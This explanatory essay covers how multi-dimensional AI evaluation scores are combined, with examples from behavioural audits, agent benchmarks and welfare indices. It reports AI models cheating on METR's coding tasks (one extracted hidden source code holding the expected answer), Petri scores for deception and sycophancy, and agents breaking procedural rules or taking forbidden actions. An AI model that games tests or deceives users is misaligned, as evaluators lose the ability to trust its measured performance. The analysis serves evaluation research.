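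*How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from real data of a total score hiding a weakness. The paper analyses measures of how closely neural networks resemble human and animal vision, so "alignment" here means similarity of perception, not pursuit of an intended goal. Much of its data came from Brain-Score, a benchmark whose overall score averages a neural score, for similarity to recorded brain activity, and a behavioural score, for similarity in classifying images.

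The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score. The behavioural scores varied more between models, so they had more influence on the average. They explained 95% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 33% for the neural scores. A researcher who used the overall ranking to choose a model of the brain could easily have picked the wrong one.

Across 80 models, 69 measures of similarity to human perception had an average pairwise correlation of 0.198, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Ahlert and colleagues conclude that, if the measures are sound, this similarity is probably multi-dimensional. Noise also weakens correlations, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. If all the measures reflected the same property, noise would have to make up about four-fifths of each measure's variance to produce an average correlation this low.

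### Overall and category scores for misaligned behaviour

Petri, an audit tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, gives both kinds of score. One language model plays a user and simulates tools in conversations with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts. In the first published test, which used 111 scenarios, the scores included one for misaligned behaviour overall and others for specific behaviours. Lower scores are better:

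| Score | Worst models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 0.42 to 0.44) | about 0.15 |
| Deception toward the user | Gemini 2.5 Pro (about 0.07), then Kimi K2 and Grok-4 | about 0.01 |
| Sycophancy | Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (about 0.04) | about 0.007 |
| Encouragement of user delusion | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 3 (about 0.02) | about 0.002 |

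The overall and category scores mostly match for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best overall score by a slight margin and the lowest scores for sycophancy and delusion. But Claude Opus 3 was one of the two worst models for sycophancy and for encouraging delusions, even though it was not among the four worst overall. Someone choosing a model to talk with distressed people would need the category scores to see this.

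The overall score is a separate judgement that also covers other behaviour, not an average of the other three scores, which are all much lower. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) warns that absolute scores depend on how many scenarios let a model misbehave in a particular way, and that this number is largely arbitrary. If only 10 of the new version's 181 scenarios allowed a model to encourage a delusion, a model that did so in all 10 would average just 0.055. The mix of scenarios also implicitly determines how much each kind of behaviour counts towards the overall score.

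A written summary can hide as much as a single score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's performance on standard safeguard tests as "broadly comparable" to that of Claude Opus 5. By category, it did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent without its usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model tested, but refused malicious requests least often.

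### Dimensions left out

A profile covers only the dimensions that someone included. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, described earlier, shows that optimisation can push an omitted attribute to its minimum. An omission can also mislead evaluators without any optimisation.

*Enabling Multi-Agent Systems as Learning Designers* (2025) compared AI systems that plan lessons. A language-model judge scored the plans on two detailed rubrics with several dimensions. The systems' scores differed by less than 7% of the scale, and all the systems scored near the maximum on several criteria. But teachers who described the plans in their own words reported clear differences in creativity and usefulness that the rubric scores did not reflect.

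Audits of AI behaviour can have similar gaps. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Both statements can be true, because a model can do better than its predecessors on an audit while other evidence, such as these incidents, makes the overall risk less certain.

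Evaluators can reduce this problem by collecting open comments, reading transcripts and recording incidents that fit no category. A single score based on the same list would have the same omissions and would also hide what was on the list.

### Chance findings and selective reporting

The more dimensions an evaluator compares, the more likely it is that at least one will show a difference by chance. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a version of the audit tool, has 38 built-in dimensions. Suppose two models behave identically, and an evaluator tests each dimension for a difference at the usual 5% level. If the tests are independent, there is an 86% chance of at least one false finding. With five dimensions, the chance is 23%.

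A common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 38 dimensions, a difference then counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0013. The evaluator needs about twice as many cases to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size.

In Sunkavalli's study, correcting the judges' scores for strictness seemed to reverse the order of 16 pairs of judges in a ranking by agreement with human markers. The largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 needed to distinguish a reversal from chance across all 66 pairs. Small real reversals remain possible, but the test gave no good evidence for any of the 16.

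Developers can also choose which results to emphasise. If two equally good models are compared on 38 dimensions, each will lead on about 19 by chance, so either developer could publish a chart of 12 dimensions on which its own model leads. *Inspect Petri* lets users select a subset of the dimensions. The main chart in *Petri 2.0* shows 12 selected dimensions, but an appendix shows all of them, so readers can check the selection.

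It is safer to fix the list of dimensions and the main comparisons before the test and publish every result. Sunkavalli did this and reported the predictions that failed. A single score also allows selective reporting, because a developer can try several sets of weights and publish the most favorable total.

### Halo effects

A judge's general impression can influence scores that should be separate, which is known as the halo effect. If an agent writes a polished report about the migration, a judge may rate its accuracy and confidentiality more highly. Researchers have documented the effect in human raters for over a century; *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites work from 1920.

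A correlation between scores doesn't prove a halo effect, because good essays are often good in several ways. Sunkavalli therefore used a statistical model to account for each essay's quality, each judge's strictness and each criterion's difficulty, then measured the correlation that remained between the scores. For a group of cheaper models, the median correlation was 0.31 when each judge scored all five criteria at once and 0.16 when it scored each criterion in a separate request. The correlation fell for five of the six judges.

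A judge's verdict on one criterion can also change when the other criteria in the request change, even if the answer stays the same. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes such cases. Scoring each criterion in a separate request avoids this too, but five criteria then need five requests instead of one.

Language models may not have a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models' halo effect was similar to or larger than that of trained human raters, but the two groups scored different essays on different criteria. On two sets of essays where models and people used the same criteria, the models' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the human raters' were 0.36 to 0.59. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the results depend heavily on the statistical model.

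Halo effects also make dominance less trustworthy. When one impression raises all of a system's scores, that system is more likely to beat another on every dimension, so a clear ranking may reflect a persuasive report rather than real advantages on all five dimensions.

### Unstated averages

Readers of a profile usually have to make a decision, so they may combine the scores in their heads with weights that nobody else can see. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) provides some indirect evidence of this. It reports how well language-model judges' scores on separate criteria predicted their overall verdicts. The scores explained 74% of the variance for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, even with formulas that allowed the criteria to interact. DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts therefore depended mostly on something other than its separate scores, unless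 they depended on those scores in a way the formulas couldn't capture.

The hidden weights can also differ from what an evaluator would want. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) altered a model's answers in different ways and measured how far the judges' overall scores fell. The judges penalised a sarcastic tone heavily but were fairly lenient about major factual errors. People may weigh these faults differently, but a manager who reads the clinic's five scores and approves outcome A has still decided how much a leak matters. If the clinic writes that decision down as a rule before seeing the results, other people can object to it.

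## Rules for combining dimensions into one verdict

A clinic choosing an agent, or a developer deciding whether to release one, needs a verdict even when no profile is at least as good as the others on every dimension. An aggregation rule turns each profile into a score, a rank or a yes-or-no answer. The rules differ mainly in compensation, which is how far a high score on one dimension can offset a low score on another.

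Suppose another agent produces outcome E, which scores 1 on completeness, accuracy, punctuality and cost, and 0.5 on confidentiality. On the scale described earlier, a confidentiality score of 0.5 means that the agent exposed the records but, according to the logs, nobody opened them. E dominates A, the perfect migration with a leak. Neither E nor B, which scores 0.8 on everything, dominates the other.

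### Five rules

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. With equal weights that add up to 1, this is the ordinary mean.
- A geometric mean multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root.
- A minimum takes the lowest score and ignores the rest.
- A gate rejects any outcome that fails a set condition. Another rule then scores the outcomes that pass.
- A lexicographic order compares outcomes on the most important dimension and looks at the next one only to break a tie.

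The table applies these rules to the three outcomes. The last column gives the confidentiality score E would need to beat B if E's other scores stayed the same.

| Rule | A | B | E | E beats B if its confidentiality is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | above 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0.8 | 0.87 | above 0.33 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | above 0.8 |
| Gate (confidentiality at least 0.5), then mean | rejected | 0.8 | 0.9 | at least 0.5 |
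| Lexicographic, confidentiality first | third | first | second | at least 0.8 |

The geometric mean ranks E above B, and the minimum reverses that order, although both rules use the same five scores. Choosing between them requires a value judgement about whether an otherwise perfect migration makes up for exposing the records. Measuring the migrations more carefully would not settle that.

In a weighted sum, dimensions trade off at a constant rate. If confidentiality has a weight of w and the other four dimensions share the rest equally, A scores 1 − w, E scores 1 − w/2 and B scores 0.8. B beats E only if w is above 0.4, and A beats B despite the leak if w is below 0.2. A weighted sum can also make a balanced option impossible to choose. If three agents score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on speed and accuracy, the third gets 0.45 whatever the weights, while one of the first two gets at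 least 0.5.

The geometric mean depends on ratios, so halving one score cancels out doubling another, and a zero on any dimension makes the combined score zero. Multiplying all the confidentiality scores by ten could change the ranking under a weighted sum, but not under the geometric mean. Moving the zero point of the confidentiality scale could change the geometric mean's ranking.

With a gate, high scores on other dimensions cannot compensate for a confidentiality score below the threshold. Above the threshold, the clinic can trade confidentiality for other things as far as the second rule permits. A lexicographic order that puts confidentiality first never allows that trade, so an outcome that scored 0.81 on confidentiality and 0 on everything else would beat B.

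The clinic can choose a rule by working backwards from cases it finds easy to judge. Suppose it would accept a confidentiality score as low as 0.6 in exchange for perfect scores on the other dimensions, but would prefer B if confidentiality were any lower. A weighted sum reproduces this preference if confidentiality has a weight of 0.5. The clinic should then check what else that weight implies. For example, a migration that leaked everything but was otherwise perfect would tie with one that scored 0.5 on every dimension. If that seems wrong, the clinic needs a different rule, perhaps one with a gate.

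### The cost of strict rules

The minimum rises only when the worst dimension improves. If the agent behind E halved its scores on the other four dimensions, its minimum would still be 0.5, so a developer who used the minimum to compare the two versions would see no difference.

Measurement error also affects the minimum more than the mean. Suppose an agent's true score is 0.8 on every dimension, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean measured score will average 0.8, but the lowest of five will average about 0.74, and the lowest of 20 about 0.71. An agent can therefore look worse only because the checklist is longer. The worst case across runs, discussed earlier, has the same problem.

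A gate rejects good systems when its detector raises false alarms. Suppose the clinic tests an agent on 100 cases and rejects it after any sign of a leak, and the leak detector raises a false alarm in 1% of cases. An agent that never leaks has only a 37% chance of passing. If the clinic tolerates up to three alarms, that agent passes 98% of the time, but an agent that really leaks in 1% of cases also passes about 86% of the time. Having a person investigate each alarm is slower, but it lets the clinic keep the strict gate without rejecting so many good agents.

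### A capped average

Some evaluation methods combine an average with a stricter rule. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks whether an agent followed its instructions on the way to a result. A language model extracts rules from the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and task. Seven evaluators, also based on a language model, then score a record of the run from 0 to 100 on different kinds of rules, such as those about the agent's replies or the order of its steps.

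Each evaluator has a weight of 3 (critical), 2 (important) or 1 (low priority). The final score is

min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

The evaluators for the agent's replies and for its plan are always critical. The evaluator for the final state normally has low priority but becomes critical if the tool detects a failed outcome, such as a booking the agent should have refused.

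With the cap, the final score depends heavily on which dimensions are classed as critical. In a simplified version with five evaluators weighted 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, if one critical evaluator (weight 3) gives 40 and the rest give 100, the average is 84 but the final score is 40. If an important evaluator (weight 2) gives the 40 instead, the cap has no effect and the final score is 89.

In the researchers' main example, an airline customer with seven reservations asks an agent to find and cancel any duplicates. The agent cancels the right two, so τ²-bench, the benchmark that supplied the task, gives it full marks. AgentPex gives it a total of 85. It scores the agent's replies at 85 because of four stylistic faults, such as telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", and that score caps the total. The agent also fails to check that the cancellations went through, and it repeatedly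 writes to the customer while calling a tool, which its instructions forbid. Neither fault lowers the total further, although an unchecked cancellation could matter much more to a customer than a subjective remark.

Sharma and colleagues tested the tool on 424 runs by three older models. In 48 (83%) of 58 runs where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks on τ²-bench, it broke at least one procedural rule. But the most common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which often makes no difference to the result. So the 83% is good evidence that outcome scores miss broken rules, but only weak evidence that they miss serious harm.

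The averages also hid differences between models. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had nearly equal averages of 62.6 and 62.9, but o4-mini scored 80.6 for following the required order of steps, compared with 63.7 for GPT-4.1. o4-mini was also the only model that skipped required identity checks, which it did seven times.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that one mistake can count twice because the extracted rules overlap. The ban on writing and calling a tool together is about the order of steps, but it may also be classified as a rule about replies. Under this formula, the second classification can add a penalty and also lower the cap, because the evaluator for replies is critical. The researchers also evaluated each run only once, so they don't know how much the scores would vary between evaluations.

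### A safety gate

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-Eval*, use a gate in a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, such as handling email, analysing videos and advising simulated clients. The score for each attempt is

safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Completion measures how much of the task the agent did. Robustness is the share of tool types the agent got working again after the testers made them fail. Safety is normally 1, but a single forbidden action sets both it and the whole score to 0.

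The benchmark has 125 rules, spread over 86 of its tasks, that forbid actions such as emailing someone the task never authorised, closing a support ticket before solving the problem, and deleting a calendar event that the request didn't mention. The researchers treat all violations alike because, they argue, an agent that takes one forbidden irreversible action "is not partially deployable".

This is a good reason for a gate on irreversible actions, such as emailing confidential data, but some of the rules cover actions that people can undo, such as closing a ticket. The researchers record the type of each violation, so others can apply a graded penalty to the published data without rerunning the agents.

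They also tested whether the 0.8 and 0.2 weights affect the ranking of the 14 models. They recalculated the scores on the 161 general tasks with other weights and used Kendall's tau to compare each new ranking with the original. Pass^3 is the share of tasks on which all three attempts succeed.

| Weight on completion | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by average score | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
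| Ranking by pass^3 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 |

Fourteen models form 91 pairs, so a value of 0.93 means about three pairs changed order, and 0.78 means about ten did.

The test is less reassuring than it looks. The published scores come from runs without deliberate tool failures, and the formula gives every such run a robustness score of 1, so changing the weights could not reward models that recover well from errors. Changing them mainly affected how much of a task an agent had to complete to pass. An attempt passes with a score above 0.75, which requires a completion score of about 0.69 with the original weights, 0.5 with equal weights and 0.75 if only completion counts. The test also left the gate in place, so it doesn't show how the ranking would change with a graded penalty.

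A gate needs reliable evidence, because one wrong reading can erase a good score or let a violation through. Claw-Eval checks for forbidden actions by matching its rules against the recorded tool calls and the logs of the services the agent used. A language-model judge given the full transcript and the grading code missed 12 of the 27 violations that the automatic check had found. When the judge was also given the logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

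Within a task, the gate prevents good scores on other dimensions from offsetting a violation. But the benchmark then averages over tasks, so a rare violation again barely lowers the overall score. If the clinic cannot tolerate a single leak, it has to apply the gate to the whole evaluation instead of to each task.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a headline score

How an evaluator treats violations can matter more than any set of weights. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

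METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
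|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds three times without cheating, fails three times without cheating, and cheats successfully four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so changes like these on the longest tasks can shift it a lot.

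Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants work done within the rules, but it may underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success overestimates its ability at the intended work, since copying a hidden answer doesn't show that the model can program. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

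METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result.

The confidence intervals do not include the uncertainty about which treatment is right. Someone who saw only "11.3 hours, 5 to 40" could not know that another defensible treatment gives 71 hours. An evaluator who uses a gate should therefore report how many attempts failed it and what the score would be without it.

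### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person in its Human Development Index. It converts each of these to an index between 0 and 1, using the logarithm of income because extra money matters less to richer people. In 2010 it switched from the arithmetic mean of the three indices to the geometric mean, which it still uses, according to UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025).

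The UNDP wanted to stop treating the dimensions as perfect substitutes, so that a country could not fully make up for poor health with high income. But the change had side effects. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income would keep a country's HDI constant if its life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe, then the poorest country in the index, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The implied value of a year of life was therefore over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, although income was only 460 times higher.

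This happens because the geometric mean depends on ratios, and Zimbabwe's income index was almost zero. The country's income was $176 per person, just above the $163 the UNDP had set as the zero point. Raising income by $14 would have doubled the income index, enough to offset a halving of the life expectancy index. Ravallion found that the new formula caused most of the fall in the value of longevity in poorer countries, and that changes to the indices' upper and lower limits could not explain it.

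Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, notes that the geometric mean can also hide progress. If a country's three indices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, and the first rises to 0.8, the arithmetic mean rises from 0.3 to 0.4 but the geometric mean stays at 0. Anand also cites Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe, with its schooling and income unchanged, would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to match the next-lowest country. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) reports that the new formula, applied to the same data, considerably lowered the scores of low-HDI countries, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

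Anand recommends returning to the arithmetic mean, under which an extra year of life adds the same amount to every country's HDI. The dollar value of that year would still vary between countries, because income would still enter as a logarithm. Ravallion instead proposed an index with less extreme trade-offs. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* argues that indices of that kind have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but give less sensible rankings of countries.

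Scoring AI systems with a geometric mean can cause the same problem. A rise in an agent's confidentiality score from 0.01 to 0.02 offsets a fall in its accuracy from 1 to 0.5. That small rise could easily be measurement error, or depend on where someone set the zero. A gate avoids this by rejecting agents with either confidentiality score, and the clinic can then use an ordinary mean for the agents that pass.

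### Combining rankings instead of scores

The mean and the minimum in the clinic's table require scores on a common scale. Benchmarks often lack one, because there is no obvious way to compare a percentage of correct answers with a response time in seconds. The geometric mean works without a common scale but needs a meaningful zero on each dimension. An evaluator can avoid both requirements by ranking the models on each metric and combining the rankings, as if each metric were a voter and each model a candidate. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies several voting rules to benchmarks in this way.

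But a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950 limits what any such rule can do. With at least three models and two metrics, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings (universal domain).
- It always produces a complete ranking without contradictions.
- If every metric ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
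- The order of two models depends only on how the metrics rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No single metric always decides the result (non-dictatorship).

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from HELM, a project that evaluates language models on several metrics. These are the results of three older models on formal logic questions. Lower is better for time and length.

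| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. A majority vote therefore gives a cycle with no best model.

Averaging the ranks always gives a ranking without cycles, but the order of two models can then depend on a third. On questions about world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 among 15 models. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, moved GPT-3.5 ahead. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed only Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed. Such reversals occurred in 44 of 57 subjects.

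In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat tasks instead of metrics as the voters. They tested seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more a benchmark's tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more its overall ranking changed after trivial alterations. A benchmark that covers many different abilities is therefore likely to have a less stable ranking.

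Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, so it does not rule out averaging scores on a fixed common scale. With such an average, adding a model doesn't change the order of the others, but someone has to justify the scale. If the evaluator instead rescales each metric so that the best model gets 1 and the worst gets 0, a new model can change the scale and reverse the order of two others.

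Gordienko and colleagues also argue that universal domain is unrealistic for benchmarks because metrics are systematically related. They identify patterns under which a majority vote meets all the other conditions. One is single-peakedness, which means the evaluator can put the models in one order, for example from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and, on either side of it, ranks models lower the further away they are. With an odd number of metrics, a majority vote over such rankings never produces a cycle.

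The researchers checked 83 sets of models with 42 combinations of metrics in each of the 57 subjects. The majority vote gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, it was consistent in 80.84% of cases. Cycles are therefore most likely when the metrics measure different things, which is also when evaluators have the most reason to use several. The sets contained a few dozen models at most, and usually far fewer, and the researchers found that larger sets were less likely to have the helpful patterns.

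If there is a cycle, the suggested first step is to check whether one model still beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can find the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choose within that group by whatever matters most in the application. On OpenML, another collection of tests, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking, another 21 had a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

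The condition against dictatorship may also be less important for metrics than for people, because a metric such as response time has no claim to equal influence, as a voter does. A lexicographic order that puts confidentiality first makes confidentiality a dictator in Arrow's sense but meets all the theorem's other conditions. A clinic may want such an order if it regards a leak as worse than any delay or expense.

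## Whether a goal can be expressed as a single number

A clinic that puts confidentiality before everything else can rank any two migrations, but a single number may not be able to represent its preferences. This matters for training as well as evaluation, because most reinforcement learning methods maximise one number. People who disagree about whether one number is enough often have different questions in mind. Some are asking whether there is a number that ranks every option as people would, while others are asking whether anyone could write it down or measure it.

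### The case for a single number

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of one reward signal. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues, including Sutton (2021), make the related suggestion that maximising reward is enough to produce abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social intelligence. They accept that an agent may have many aims, but hold that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, as well as trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

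The main theoretical support comes from economics. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, list their four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
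- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: mixing X and Y with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if a utility function represents them. This function gives every outcome a number, so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected (average) utility. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales, but everything else is fixed.

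To find its utilities, the clinic could assign 1 to a perfect migration and 0 to outcome A, which was perfect except for a leak. It would then look for the gamble between these two that it considers as good as outcome B, which scored 0.8 on everything. If that gamble is a 90% chance of a perfect migration and a 10% chance of A, B has a utility of 0.9. Suppose the same method gives 0.7 to outcome E, where the records were exposed but nobody opened them. A coin toss between E and a perfect migration then has an expected utility of 0.85, so the clinic must prefer B to the coin toss.

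The theorem does not specify how utility depends on the five dimensions. The clinic's utility function could give 0 to every migration with a leak, however good the other scores. The theorem therefore does not justify using the mean of the five scores or their cosine similarity to the goal.

### Absolute priorities

A goal with an absolute priority violates continuity. Suppose the clinic cares first about avoiding a leak and considers punctuality only to break ties. It compares three migrations:

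- X: no leak, on time
- Y: no leak, one day late
- Z: a leak, on time

The clinic prefers X to Y and Y to Z. Continuity requires some gamble between X and Z to be exactly as good as Y. But any gamble that includes Z carries some risk of a leak, so the clinic ranks it below Y, and a gamble without Z is just X, which the clinic prefers to Y. If X has a utility of 1 and Z has 0, no number can represent Y's utility, because it would have to be less than 1 but greater than 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and every other number below 1.

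When outcomes are certain, a single number can sometimes put confidentiality strictly ahead of punctuality. If confidentiality scores come in steps of 0.1 and punctuality scores lie between 0 and 1, then 11 × confidentiality + punctuality always puts confidentiality first, because one step of confidentiality adds 1.1 and punctuality can add at most 1. If confidentiality can vary continuously, no weight is large enough. Probabilities also vary continuously, so the same problem arises when the clinic has to compare risks.

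Few people would hold to an absolute priority once they considered small risks. Every real migration has some chance of a leak, so under an absolute priority the clinic would have to accept a year's delay to reduce that chance from 1 in a million to 0.9 in a million. If the clinic would accept at most an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of a leak to avoid a day's delay, then Y has a utility of 0.9999 and the axiom holds. A large finite weight may describe the clinic's values better than the absolute rule it started with.

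### Limits on risk

Some goals set a limit on a probability. Suppose the clinic wants to save as much money as possible while keeping the chance of a leak at 1% or less:

| Option | Chance of a leak | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Agent F | 1% | $5,000 |
| Agent G | 2% | $10,000 |
| Coin toss between agent F and no migration | 0.5% | $2,500 |
| Coin toss between agent G and no migration | 1% | $5,000 |

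The clinic prefers F to G because G exceeds the limit. But it prefers the coin toss with G to the coin toss with F, because both tosses are within the limit and the one with G saves more. This reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with constraints can violate both independence and continuity.

The clinic can't reproduce its preference for F by putting a price on leaks either. If a leak costs more than $500,000, not migrating is better than using either agent, and if it costs less, G is better than F.

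The usual defence of independence is that people who violate it may abandon their own plans. If the clinic chooses the coin toss with G and the result is to migrate, it faces a 2% risk and wants to switch to F. A clinic that judges each outcome instead of its probability avoids this reversal. It can give every leak a very low utility without violating any of the four axioms.

The economist Maurice Allais showed that people also violate independence in choices about money. Many prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In each choice, both options include an 89% chance of the same outcome, and the two choices differ only in that outcome, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. Bowling and colleagues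 respond to evidence of human irrationality by separating a goal from how people behave in pursuit of it. This is fair if people would change their answers after seeing the inconsistency, but some may care about certainty itself.

### Incomparable values

Completeness rules out options that a person can't rank. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be "greater" than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as length or mass. Values such as happiness and justice may be incomparable in a similar way.

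Suppose agent H protects patients' privacy better, while agent J gets test results to doctors sooner. After long discussion, a clinic can't say that either is better. A small discount can test whether they are equally good. If they were, taking $100 off H's price would make H better than J. If the clinic still can't say which is better, the two were not equally good.

No single utility function fits these judgements. Since neither agent is better, H and J would need the same utility. The discounted H would also need the same utility as J, and therefore as H at full price. But the clinic prefers to pay less for the same agent, so the discounted H would need a higher utility than H at full price.

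One alternative is to use several utility functions and call one option better than another only if it scores higher on all of them. For example, one function could give H 0.80 and J 0.70, while another gives H 0.60 and J 0.75. If the discount adds 0.01 to H in both, the functions still rank H and J differently, but both rank H higher with the discount than without it. This works like Pareto dominance and has the same disadvantage of often giving no ranking.

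The clinic still has to buy one of the agents, but it can do so without believing that the one it picks is better. It might toss a coin or follow a rule such as "buy from the local supplier". Its choice therefore doesn't necessarily reveal which agent it values more, although a defender of completeness can say that it does. A developer who trains a reward function on such choices would build in a precise trade-off between privacy and speed that nobody at the clinic endorses.

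### Rewards that depend only on the present

Even if the clinic's preferences satisfy all four axioms, the standard form of reward may not be able to represent them. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function can assign a value to a complete history of what the agent saw and did, but most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state).

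Bowling and colleagues note that anyone with a utility function for histories can define each step's reward as the resulting change in utility. But computing this reward could require remembering the whole history. They prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences over histories if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. Under this axiom, adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor can depend on the step but not on the histories. An early step can make a later choice matter less but can't reverse which choice is better.

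Suppose an agent moves the records of two departments, one after the other, and must choose format 1 or 2 for each. The clinic doesn't mind which format it uses, as long as both departments get the same one. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for using each format in the first department, and b₁ and b₂ the (discounted) rewards in the second. Two conditions follow:

- Using format 1 twice must beat switching from 1 to 2, so a₁ + b₁ > a₁ + b₂, which means b₁ > b₂.
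- Using format 2 twice must beat switching from 2 to 1, so a₂ + b₂ > a₂ + b₁, which means b₂ > b₁.

These conditions contradict each other, so no Markov reward expresses this simple goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives similar examples, including an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever that is.

The problem disappears if the state includes the format used for the first department, because the reward can then depend on whether the second format matches. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that other ways of specifying goals can also express an ordering of this kind. One is a reward machine, which keeps a small memory of what has happened so far. A single number can therefore express this goal if the reward can depend on what happened earlier.

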